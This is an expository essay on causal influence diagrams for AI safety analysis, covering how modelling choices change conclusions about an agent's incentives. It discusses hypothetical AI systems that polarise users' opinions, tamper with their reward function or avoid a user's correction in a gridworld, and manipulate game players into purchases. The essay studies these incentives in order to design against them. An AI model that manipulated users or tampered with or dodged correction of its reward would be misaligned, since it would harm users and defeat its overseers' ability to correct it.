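# How Modelling Choices Change the Conclusions of Causal Incentive Analysis

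## How a causal influence diagram yields a conclusion about incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what it is trying to maximise, and how the decision affects that quantity through the rest of the world. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices, in work going back at least to Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1984. AI safety researchers instead take an AI system's objective and surroundings as given and use the diagrams to work out what a competent optimiser of that objective would try to bring about, ideally before anyone has built the system. For example, they ask whether a recommender would gain by changing its users' opinions, or whether a learning system would gain by reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that computes its reward.

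An analyst can answer many questions about incentives from the graph alone, by checking whether a certain path of arrows exists, without knowing any probabilities or the system's inner workings. Researchers still use causal influence diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. But two careful people can draw the same system differently, and sometimes they would then reach different conclusions about its incentives.

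### Nodes, arrows and policies

A diagram has three types of node. A decision node is a variable that the agent sets. A utility node is a number that the agent wants to be large, and if there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum. Every other variable is a chance node, which follows a fixed probability rule given its parents. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Arrows stand for causal influence and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link because it represents something the agent knows when it decides. A policy is the agent's rule for picking a decision from what it observes.

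Much of this literature uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) draws it with five nodes. The user has original opinions, and the system has a model of them. An information link runs from that model to the decision node, the choice of posts. The posts and the original opinions both affect the user's influenced opinions. Clicks, the utility node, depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

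Calculating anything requires more than the graph. A structural causal influence model gives every node except the decision a function that determines its value from its parents and its own random input. The model also specifies a probability distribution under which these random inputs are independent. The decision node gets its function when the agent adopts a policy, which completes the model and gives every variable a definite distribution. The model uses functions with separate random inputs, rather than simpler conditional probabilities, so that one can ask what would have happened to the same user, with the same random inputs, if the system had shown something else.

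*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. The two can lead to different predictions. If a recommender's model of its users leaves out the effect of posts on opinions, a diagram of its beliefs has no arrow from posts to opinions, even though a diagram of the world does.

Now some numbers, invented for illustration. The user starts out moderate. A neutral post leaves the user moderate, and a polarising post makes the user extreme. The expected clicks per post are:

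| | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Polarising post | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A moderate user likes the polarising post less than the neutral one. But seeing the polarising post makes the user extreme, so the system chooses between 0.5 expected clicks (neutral post, moderate user) and 0.7 (polarising post, extreme user). A system that maximises clicks therefore shows the polarising post.

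### The instrumental control incentive

The best policy in this example makes the user extreme. That alone does not settle whether the system has an incentive to make the user extreme, since the change of opinion could be a by-product of a choice that pays off for other reasons. To separate the two cases, Everitt and colleagues defined the instrumental control incentive. Write $D$ for the decision, $X$ for the variable in question, $U$ for total utility and $pa(D)$ for what the agent observes. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for all optimal policies, some decision $d$ gives

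$$E[U_{X_d} \mid pa(D)] \neq E[U \mid pa(D)].$$

The right-hand side is ordinary expected utility under the optimal policy. On the left, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken had the decision been $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes that value but the agent's actual decision is unchanged. So the definition changes only the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through $X$.

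Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same test more intuitively in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. In their version, the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in all other ways. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an incentive on $X$. In the recommender, if the copy that acts through opinion is set to "neutral" and the other is left at "polarising", the user stays moderate and sees a polarising post, which earns 0.4 clicks instead of 0.7. The two numbers differ and the polarising post is the only optimal policy, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

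The definition is stricter than "the agent changes $X$" in one way and looser in another. Changing a single entry in the click table is enough to see both:

| Change to the click table | Best post | Clicks | Clicks if opinion were as under the other post | Incentive on opinion? | User made extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Polarising | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate users give the polarising post 0.7 | Polarising | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
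| Extreme users give the polarising post 0.45 | Neutral | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | No |

In the middle row, the polarising post is popular with everybody. The system still shows it and the user still becomes extreme, but the clicks would be just as high if the user had stayed moderate, so the change of opinion is a side effect. In the last row, the system shows the neutral post and the user's opinion doesn't change. There is still an incentive, because the neutral post would get more clicks from an extreme user, but the system can only make the user extreme by showing the polarising post, which would lose it clicks. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the agent's influence on the variable matters to its score. It does not mean the agent will manipulate users, and its absence does not guarantee that users come out unchanged.

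The condition "for all optimal policies" matters when more than one policy is optimal. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability and watches anything that matches the preference or is addictive. The system observes the preference and earns 1 whenever the user watches. Two deterministic policies are optimal: match the preference, or always show addictive content. Suppose the model also had a node for whether the content has hooked the user. Under the addictive policy, an unhooked user would stop watching and utility would fall from 1 to 0. Under the matching policy, the user watches either way. Because the node makes no difference to utility under one of the optimal policies, there is no instrumental control incentive on it. This conclusion seems right about the objective, which does not favour hooking anyone, but it offers little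 reassurance if training produces the addictive policy.

### What a path proves, and what a missing path proves

The graph is enough for a first answer, without the click table. *Agent Incentives* proves that, in a diagram with a single decision node, an instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the recommender, posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so an instrumental control incentive on opinion is possible. There can be no such incentive on the original opinions, because no directed path leads to them from the decision.

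The two halves of this theorem differ greatly in strength, and their proofs show why. If no directed path runs from $D$ to $X$, then a different decision could not have changed $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$ for every value of the random inputs. If no directed path runs from $X$ to a utility node, then $X_d$ may differ from $X$, but the difference does not affect utility. Either way, the two expectations are equal. This argument does not depend on any particular function or probability, so a missing path rules out the incentive in every model that fits the graph.

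To prove the other half, Everitt and colleagues only have to exhibit one model in which the incentive exists. They pick a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, let the decision be 0 or 1, make each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility drops to 0. The proof is valid, but this model may be nothing like the system under study.

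A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities compatible with it produces the incentive. A model, which specifies those functions and probabilities, either *has* the incentive or lacks it. The models in all three rows of the table above share one graph, which admits an incentive on opinion, but the model in the middle row does not have one.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, acknowledge that a graph can admit an incentive that the real system lacks. They cite a 1995 result by Christopher Meek on ordinary causal graphs, roughly that variables which the graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives. In the table, the incentive disappears in the middle row only because the two values are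 both exactly 0.7, and it would return if one were 0.69. But an incentive worth a hundredth of a click counts the same as one worth three tenths. The 2021 paper notes that the graphical results do not help compare the strength of different incentives, so knowing that an incentive is almost always present may tell a designer little about whether to worry.

So the safety-relevant conclusions, those of the form "this system has no incentive to do that", depend on which arrows the modeller left out. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states formally that the assumptions in causal diagrams in general are expressed by the missing arrows, not the ones present. An extra arrow can only add to the incentives that a graph admits, but if the modeller omits an arrow that belongs there, the analysis can miss an incentive that the real system has.

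One sort of arrow is harmless in this respect. With a single decision node, a path that starts at the decision can never pass through an information link, because it would have to return to where it began and so form a loop. The modeller can therefore be wrong about what the agent observes and still get the right answer about which instrumental control incentives the graph admits. (The answer for a particular model can change, since the optimal policy may depend on what the agent observes.)

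The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. The 2019 paper calls this assumption "almost always unrealistic" but defends it on the ground that systems approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent. Ward and colleagues define whether an agent *intends* an outcome by asking whether another action would have been just as good if it, too, were guaranteed to cause that outcome. This hypothetical differs from the one used to define instrumental control incentives, but they prove that the two concepts have the same graphical criterion, so a mistake in the graph would affect both analyses.

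### Value of information and value of control

Value of information is one of two older concepts that have their own graphical tests. A variable $X$ has value of information if the agent could achieve strictly higher expected utility by observing $X$ before deciding than by not observing it. The concept applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision.

The test relies on d-separation, a rule for deciding whether one variable can carry information about another when certain variables are known. Information passes along a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) unless B is known. It passes through a collider (A → B ← C) only if B, or something downstream of B, is known. To test whether a graph admits value of information for $X$, one first adds an information link from $X$ to the decision. The graph admits it if and only if some path then carries information between $X$ and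 a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

The 2019 paper's example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system cannot observe physical activity, but it observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The step count is useful because it reflects physical activity. The distance estimate adds no information once the system has the step count, so the information link from the estimate to the recommendation is called nonrequisite. Deleting all the nonrequisite links from the graph gives its minimal reduction.

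A variable has value of control if letting the agent also choose the function that sets it would raise the agent's best attainable utility. This is possible in a given graph if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to a utility node. The step counter's firmware meets this condition, since better firmware would mean a better-informed recommendation. The distance estimate does not, because its only path to fitness used a link that the minimal reduction removes.

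A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. In the recommender example, the graph allows the user's original opinions to have value of control, although nothing the system does can affect them. Everitt and colleagues present the instrumental control incentive as a refinement that keeps only what the agent can influence. This is correct at the level of graphs, because any variable on a path from the decision to utility also passes the test for value of control. In a particular model, however, there can be an instrumental control incentive on a variable that has no value of control. With the original click table, the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but opinion has no value of control because the system already obtains 0.7, the largest entry in the table, and would gain nothing from direct power over the user's opinion.

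### Removing the incentive by changing the objective

A designer can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, but the objective is easier to change. The 2021 paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the new diagram, the utility node has arrows from the posts and from the model of the original opinions, and none from the influenced opinions. Posts still change opinions, but that path no longer reaches the utility node.

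The system now scores each post by how the original, moderate user would respond to it. With the numbers above, the neutral post scores 0.5 and the polarising post 0.4, so the system shows the neutral one. The redesign therefore lowers real clicks from 0.7 to 0.5. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and so to pick posts that suit the user. It has no incentive on opinion, whatever values the click table contains, because that conclusion rests on a missing path.

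The redesigned system can still change opinions. If moderate users had clicked on the polarising post at a rate of 0.6, the system would have shown it anyway, and the user would have become extreme as a side effect. The more practical worry is the predictor, which Everitt and colleagues warn must predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the changes of opinion that earlier posts have caused. If its training data came from users whom polarising posts had already made extreme, it would predict 0.7 for the polarising post. The system would then still show that post, even though the diagram contained no problematic path. They suggest training the predictor on posts offered individually. The diagram's accuracy therefore depends on how the training data was collected, which the diagram does not show.

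A designer can break either half of the path from decision to utility. The 2019 paper considers a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. Its answers affect the world, so it could gain by making self-fulfilling prophecies, such as predicting a company's bankruptcy and thereby frightening off its investors. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, called a counterfactual oracle, is to flip a biased coin for each question. On one result, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens, which cuts the arrows into the reward. On the other, nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, and the reward depends on how the answer compares with what happened. The system therefore has no incentive to influence the world through its answers, because they can do so only when its reward is fixed at 0.

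### How much an accurate diagram leaves open

All of this takes the diagram as given. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams and compares the main proposals of the time for building safe artificial general intelligence. It gives two requirements for an accurate diagram. First, a directed path should run from one variable to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. Second, the graph must not imply that two variables are independent given some others when they are in fact dependent given those others.

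These requirements rule out some diagrams that passive observation could never show to be wrong. In the recommender, the post fully determines whether the user ends up extreme, so one could delete the arrow from opinion to clicks and let clicks depend on the post alone, with values of 0.5 for a neutral post and 0.7 for a polarising one. This second diagram yields the same joint distribution of posts, opinions and clicks as the original under every policy the system could adopt, yet it admits no incentive on opinion. The two diagrams differ only over the entries 0.4 and 0.6, which describe combinations of post and opinion that never arise unless someone intervenes on the opinion directly. *Agent Incentives* uses a similar pair of diagrams in an appendix to argue that the arrows must reflect the full causal structure of the environment. The second diagram fails this requirement, which is stronger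 than what earlier work on influence diagrams had demanded.

But more than one diagram can be accurate. Everitt and colleagues say that the requirements "put heavy constraints" on the modeller but usually leave some choices open. The modeller may merge variables, split one into several, or leave some out, and can sometimes choose which parts of a system to treat as agents. Everitt and colleagues discuss these choices mainly as a trade-off between detail and the big picture, and they do not ask whether a different choice would have changed their comparison of the proposals.

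More recent work has automated part of drawing the diagram. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that starts from a causal graph of the variables and adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows into the node from that variable and its direct effects. Other variables get no utility node, even if they matter as means to an end. The algorithm takes the choice of variables as given.

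The 2019 paper on agent incentives lists the need to know the diagram as a limitation of its method and expresses hope for more systematic principles of modelling. In the meantime, it suggests repeating the path test for several possible structures when the structure is uncertain, since the test is simple. It does not say how to choose those structures, or what a designer should conclude when they give different results.

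## Dividing, merging and leaving out variables

Much research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to take actions that earn reward, describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward $R_t$ depends on the state. A causal influence diagram of this process has one chance node per time step for the state of the whole environment, including the objects the agent works with, the people around it and the computer that calculates its reward.

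The path test is not much use on this diagram. A directed path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the state. This is to be expected, since an agent that cannot gain by changing the state has no reason to do anything. But the same path represents both doing the task and rewriting the program that computes the reward. A designer cannot use the diagram to check for reward tampering until it represents the two with different variables.

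### Splitting the state

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state in two. In their diagram $S_t$ describes only the task, while a separate node $\Theta_t$ holds the parameters of the implemented reward function, the one actually running in the system. The reward becomes $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, and two paths now lead from the first action to the next reward:

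$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by changing $S_2$. Tampering with the reward function goes through $\Theta_2$.

Their example is a small gridworld. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its intended task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two tiles hold reward parameters, and the reward at each time step is

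$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and changes sign when the agent steps on its tile. Both start with the wrong sign, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. A user stands on another tile, and visiting the user sets both parameters to their intended values.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Supposing that the agent can get all of them into the goal area, the reward per time step once everything is in place would be:

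| Plan | Rock parameter | Diamond parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver the rocks | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter, deliver everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward therefore flips the diamond parameter and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one. In this example, the agent must neither walk around the user nor visit the parameter tiles. An agent that keeps away from the user and delivers rocks has therefore tampered even if it never steps on the tiles, because it has avoided being corrected.

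The definition depends on those conditions and on someone reading certain tiles as a reward function. Everitt and colleagues point this out and conclude that this kind of tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". If the tile values are put back into the state, the reward is a fixed function of that larger state, and the moves, the rewards and the best plan are the same as before. A game designer could have produced the same process by making it a rule that stepping on a tile makes diamonds valuable, and then flipping the tile would be good play. Because the process is the same in both cases, people can only tell them apart by what they intend the tiles to be.

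Even with the state split, the graph shows only that influencing the reward function may benefit the agent, not which influence is inappropriate. A visit to the user also works through $\Theta_2$, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ covers accepting a correction as well as forging one. The split also doesn't capture a problem that Everitt and colleagues treat separately, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone but feeds it misleading information. To represent that, a modeller has to separate the true state from the reward function's input. The modeller therefore needs some idea of the possible forms of tampering before deciding what to split.

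The split does give designers a place to intervene. One remedy, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is to have the agent evaluate predicted future states with its current reward function. In a diagram with one decision, this replaces the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$ with one from $\Theta_1$, which the agent can no longer affect, and leaves the path through the task unchanged. A diagram with a single state node would have no such arrow to replace.

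### What merging preserves

Splitting the state in the gridworld did not reverse any conclusion, because the state admitted an incentive and each of its two parts does too. Merging variables, the reverse operation, helps show when a conclusion can change.

A diagram with one decision $D$ and one utility node $U$ can be simplified by replacing a group of chance nodes $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with a single node $M$ whose value is the list of all their values. $M$ inherits every arrow between one of the $X_i$ and a node outside the group, and arrows within the group disappear. If the original graph has a directed path from $D$ through some $X_i$ to $U$, replacing each merged node on that path with $M$ and cutting out any repetition gives a directed path from $D$ through $M$ to $U$. So if the original graph admits an incentive on any of the $X_i$, the merged graph admits one on $M$. A designer who finds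 that the merged graph rules out an incentive on $M$ can therefore conclude that there is none on any of the $X_i$ without drawing the finer graph, provided the merger was done correctly.

A "maybe" does not carry over in the same way. Suppose a recommender's posts affect a user's mood, but mood does not affect clicks. The user also has fixed tastes, which affect clicks but which posts cannot change. The graph therefore admits no incentive on mood or taste. If we merge the two into one node called "user state", posts affect the user state and the user state affects clicks, so the merged graph admits an incentive on it. This path is an artefact of the merging, because it enters the node through mood and leaves through taste.

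Anyone who has the functions as well as the graph can detect this false alarm. The definition of the instrumental control incentive sets the user state to the value it would have had under a different post. This changes only the mood component, and clicks depend only on taste, so expected utility stays the same. The merged model therefore has no instrumental control incentive, even though its graph admits one.

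It would be natural to conclude that calculating with the merged variable is always at least as safe as reading the merged graph. It isn't. Let the recommender choose between a plain post ($D=0$) and a sensational one ($D=1$). The sensational post raises the user's curiosity $C$ by one unit and fatigue $F$ by one unit, so $C = D$ and $F = D$, and clicks are

$$U = D + C - F.$$

The sensational post is the only optimal choice and gives clicks of 1. If curiosity alone had the value it would have had under the plain post, clicks would be $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on curiosity. If both curiosity and fatigue had their values under the plain post, clicks would still be $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so the system has no such incentive on the merged variable, because the two effects cancel. A finding of no incentive on a merged variable also applies to its parts if it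 follows from a missing path in the merged graph, but it may not if it was calculated from the numbers.

Some mergers produce a graph that is not a causal influence diagram. If a modeller merges the recommender's nodes for original and influenced opinions into a single "opinions" node, the graph contains a loop, which the definition forbids: opinions affect the system's model of the user, the model affects the choice of posts, and the posts affect opinions. The redesign that removed the recommender's incentive on opinion depended on keeping those two nodes separate.

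### Leaving a variable out

A modeller can also leave out a variable. To remove a chance node $X$ that the agent does not observe, the modeller draws an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children and builds $X$'s function into the children's functions. Every directed path through $X$ becomes a shorter path, and every new arrow corresponds to an old path, so the conclusions about the remaining variables stay the same, but there is no longer a conclusion about $X$. If an analyst marks every node that admits an incentive, a reader may take the lack of a mark for $X$ to mean that $X$ admits none.

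In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues include a diagram of reward modelling, in which a system learns what to pursue from human feedback. To keep the diagram simple, they leave out the reward model that training produces and let the feedback data affect the rewards directly. Someone who searches the diagram for an incentive to tamper with the reward model will find none, because the reward model has no node. If the agent could edit the reward model's files, correctly removing that node would leave an arrow from the agent's actions directly to later rewards. The diagram has no such arrow, so it still relies on the assumption that actions affect rewards only through the state and the feedback.

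Removal fails when the variable has several children and some randomness of its own, because the children then share that randomness, whereas the models described in the previous section give each variable an independent random input. In reward modelling, the person's preferences are such a variable, since they are unobserved and influence every piece of feedback. Suppose the person is equally likely to prefer diamonds or rocks and always answers truthfully. If the first answer favours diamonds, the second will too. Without the preferences, the graph implies that, once the agent's behaviour is known, the first answer carries no information about the second, so learning from feedback would be impossible. An arrow from the first answer to the second would restore the dependence, but it would also wrongly imply that falsifying the first answer changes the second. Everitt and colleagues therefore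 keep the preferences in the diagram.

In a model with a single decision, omitting a common cause that the agent cannot influence does not change the path test's results, because such a variable never lies on a directed path from the decision. A "no" from the test remains sound even if random inputs are correlated in ways the model leaves out, because the proof does not use their independence. The omission can, however, cause errors in questions about information, such as whether it is worth observing one answer to predict the next. It can also change which policy is optimal, and therefore whether a particular model has an incentive that its graph allows.

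Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) give an example with the same pattern in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*. In their toy model, environmental stress affects both smoking and lung cancer, and forcing someone to smoke raises the probability of cancer from 12% to 62%. A smaller model without stress reproduces both figures exactly, so it makes no error about that intervention. But when they reconstruct the original joint distribution from the smaller model, the discrepancy is about 0.44, where 0 means a perfect match.

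Leaving out a common effect causes a different problem, this time in judging what a person should value. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* requires a graph to include all shared effects of any two of its variables, a condition it calls value sufficiency. Its example is an antibiotic that can cause an adverse reaction in patients with a certain risk factor. If the modeller leaves out the reaction, nothing connects the risk factor to the antibiotic, so the risk factor looks irrelevant to whether the drug is worth giving. To fix this, the modeller adds the reaction, assigns it a value given its own effects, and revises the value terms of only its direct causes.

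### A variable hidden inside an arrow

Leaving out an intermediate variable can matter a great deal when the designer uses the diagram to build the objective, although in the examples so far the only apparent harm was the missing verdict. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman found such a case in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). They were responding to an earlier version of the recommender redesign, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a 2020 preprint by Ryan Carey and colleagues. The redesign replaces the influenced opinions with the original ones. Armstrong and Gorman add the words "everything else being equal" to this and ask what "everything else" includes.

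Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell expensive items, a tactic for which they cite a patent. A new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, concludes that the weapon made the difference and buys it. The decision $\pi$ is the choice of opponent, $R_0$ is the player's original ranking of the items, $R$ is the ranking after the match, and utility is the money spent. To remove the incentive to distort the ranking, the designer replaces $R$ with $R_0$ when predicting purchases. But the choice of opponent also affects purchases in other ways, which the first diagram shows as a single arrow. Armstrong and Gorman then draw one of these, the player's knowledge of how to play, $K$, as a separate node.

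In the first version of the story, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that is no better in play. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword costs 20. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same for both, but only the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking of the two. The system has seen that players who know swords are useful and rank the two equally buy the cheaper one. With the original ranking put back, it therefore predicts that the player will spend 5 after either match, so the redesign succeeds in removing its reason to prefer the manipulative one.

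In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace. It is still no better than the longsword, but it takes different skills, and players who see a mace in action begin to learn how to use one. Now $K$ and $R$ change together:

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge $K$ | Ranking | Purchase | Ever observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Equal (original) | 5 | Yes |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace higher | 20 | Yes |
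| Mace, original ranking put back | Mace skills | Equal (original) | Unknown | No |

The redesigned objective depends on the bottom row, which the data do not determine. The system could learn either of two hypotheses that fit every game it has seen. If it learns that purchases follow the ranking, it predicts 5 for the mace match and leaves the player alone. If it learns that purchases follow knowledge, it predicts 20 and pushes the mace. In the second case, knowledge serves as a proxy for the ranking that the designer tried to remove, and the redesign has no effect on behaviour.

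The two recommender diagrams in the previous section also differed on combinations that never arise. There the ambiguity was a problem for whoever drew the diagram, but here it is a problem for the learning algorithm, which has to fill in the missing combination somehow.

Real data would be messier, but Armstrong and Gorman don't think this would help much. With enough players, some will see the mace and keep their original ranking, but they will be unusual people, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its policy for everyone on the artist. A flexible predictor that extrapolates to unseen combinations will also tend to favour the actions that paid best before the redesign, because outcomes typical of manipulation remain correlated with high spending. Armstrong and Gorman expect the manipulation to persist, or the system's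 behaviour to become unpredictable, whenever $K$ and $R$ share information.

The critique does not apply to every case. In the comments, Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs under the name counterfactual planning, describes a recommender that shows up to five posts in sequence, stopping when the user doesn't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 expected clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so a click-maximiser shows pandas. A system that assumes unchanged opinions values the panda sequence at about 0.66 clicks and shows cats. The design works here because the combination it relies on, a panda post and a user who is not yet fond of pandas, occurs every time someone sees a first panda post, whereas the corresponding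 combination never occurs in the mace example.

Carey's group agreed that a system with no control incentive on a variable can still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and utility are statistically dependent. But they said the concept captures whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. To stress this, they changed the name from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", which Everitt and colleagues use in the published version, *Agent Incentives*. Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that" because, with shared information, the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Carey's group conceded that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there.

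Another commenter correctly noted that the post leaves the graphical criterion unchallenged. If the objective really is the amount players would spend with their original ranking, influencing the ranking cannot raise it. Armstrong and Gorman also have a point when they argue that training may not produce that objective. Their claim matters more to a designer, because calling the influence a "side effect" makes it sound incidental, whereas in the mace example the system picks the same opponent, and brings in the same money, as it did before anyone changed the objective.

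Holtman objected to the way they had redrawn the diagram. Once they add $K$, no arrow runs directly from the choice of opponent to purchases, so the choice can affect purchases only through knowledge and ranking. This is implausible, because an opponent who steals all the player's possessions would also raise spending, as the player would have to replace them. The objection is accurate, but restoring the arrow makes the learning problem worse. The first sword example worked only because purchases depended on knowledge and ranking alone, which let the system use its data from longsword matches. If the choice of opponent also affects purchases directly, the system needs data on the combination "flashy sword, original ranking", and it has none.

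Holtman also argued that the number of nodes on a path depends only on the chosen level of abstraction, since a path through a node can always be replaced with a single arrow that gives equivalent predictions. The rule for removing a variable shows that this is correct for predictions. However, a counterfactual objective can hold fixed only the variables in the diagram. Holtman shows how, with $K$ included, the designer can replace knowledge as well as ranking with its original value. The designer could keep extracting variables from the remaining arrow and treating them in the same way, but each step would make the system less able to do its job, and Holtman remarks that it would eventually be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

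Armstrong and Gorman point to a safer kind of counterfactual, about a future random event that is independent of everything the system does now. The coin flip in Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is one such event, and the system can learn from both results because both occur. A later paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalises the original approach. Its method trains agents to maximise only the effects of their actions on reward that do not pass through a "delicate state", such as a person's opinions. The paper states that such methods depend on assumptions. One of these must be that the designer can separate the delicate state from everything else that changes with it.

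### Criteria for choosing variables

Philosophers of causation met this problem well before AI safety researchers did. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) notes that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions depending on the variables chosen, and argues that some choices are still better than others. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the world determines which equations are correct once a modeller has picked the variables, but that there need not be an objectively right set of variables to pick.

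They do offer ways to criticise a bad set of variables. In their best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering treats the children symmetrically, so it counts both throws as causes. To single out Suzy's, the modeller has to add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Deciding between two possible causes requires a variable whose value depends on which of them was responsible. The single state node in a Markov decision process has a similar flaw. The state includes whether reward came from the task or from a change to the reward function, but the graph has no separate variable for this.

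Another of their rules is that different variables must not stand for logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, it makes no sense to set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". This rule helps to clarify the mace example. If a player could have mace skills and still rank the weapons equally, the missing combination is merely rare, and a designer could in principle learn about it by experiment, for instance by teaching mace skills without the rigged match. If having the skills partly consists in thinking well of maces, no experiment would help, and $K$ and $R$ were badly chosen. Armstrong and Gorman write that both variables encode the player's judgements about swords and maces, which suggests that each description is partly true.

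Merging can also make an intervention ambiguous. The standard example is total cholesterol, which adds together LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The effect of raising the total by 20 units depends on which component rises. *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso, places total cholesterol among the "ill-defined" variables that can mislead causal inference. The merged node $M$ in the derivation above avoids this problem because it keeps the full list of values. If a node keeps only a sum or an average, the quantity $U_{X_d}$ in the definition of the instrumental control incentive may have no definite value. A node for "engagement" that added up a user's interest and compulsion would have this problem.

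Halpern and Hitchcock also raise the possibility that a causal verdict might flip back and forth as a modeller adds variables, in which case a lawyer could reasonably object to any particular model. If the verdict eventually settles, that is a strong reason to accept it. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, warned that extra variables "can fundamentally change the model". The path test for incentives is more stable. As a modeller splits a node ever more finely, the verdict can change from "some part of it admits an incentive" to "no part does", but by the argument about merged paths it can never change back. This assumes that each coarse graph is a correct merger of the next finer one. If the modeller discovers a forgotten arrow, the verdict can change in either direction.

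Work on causal abstraction tries to turn such rules into measurable criteria. The central idea is that intervening in a detailed model and then summarising the result should give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model. According to Zennaro and colleagues, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition of this type in 2017, relative to a chosen set of interventions, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern strengthened it in 2019 to exclude degenerate cases. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) expresses the idea in terms of clusters, requiring each high-level mechanism to be compatible with the mechanisms of the corresponding low-level variables.

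Zennaro and colleagues show that agreement about interventions is not enough, because a model whose only variable has one possible value agrees perfectly with any other model. They therefore propose penalising lost information as well. Yet even both criteria together would not give a designer a reason to split the state of a Markov decision process into the task state and the reward parameters. A single node that lists both loses no information and makes no mistakes about interventions on the pair. It loses only the separate arrows for each, which the path test requires.

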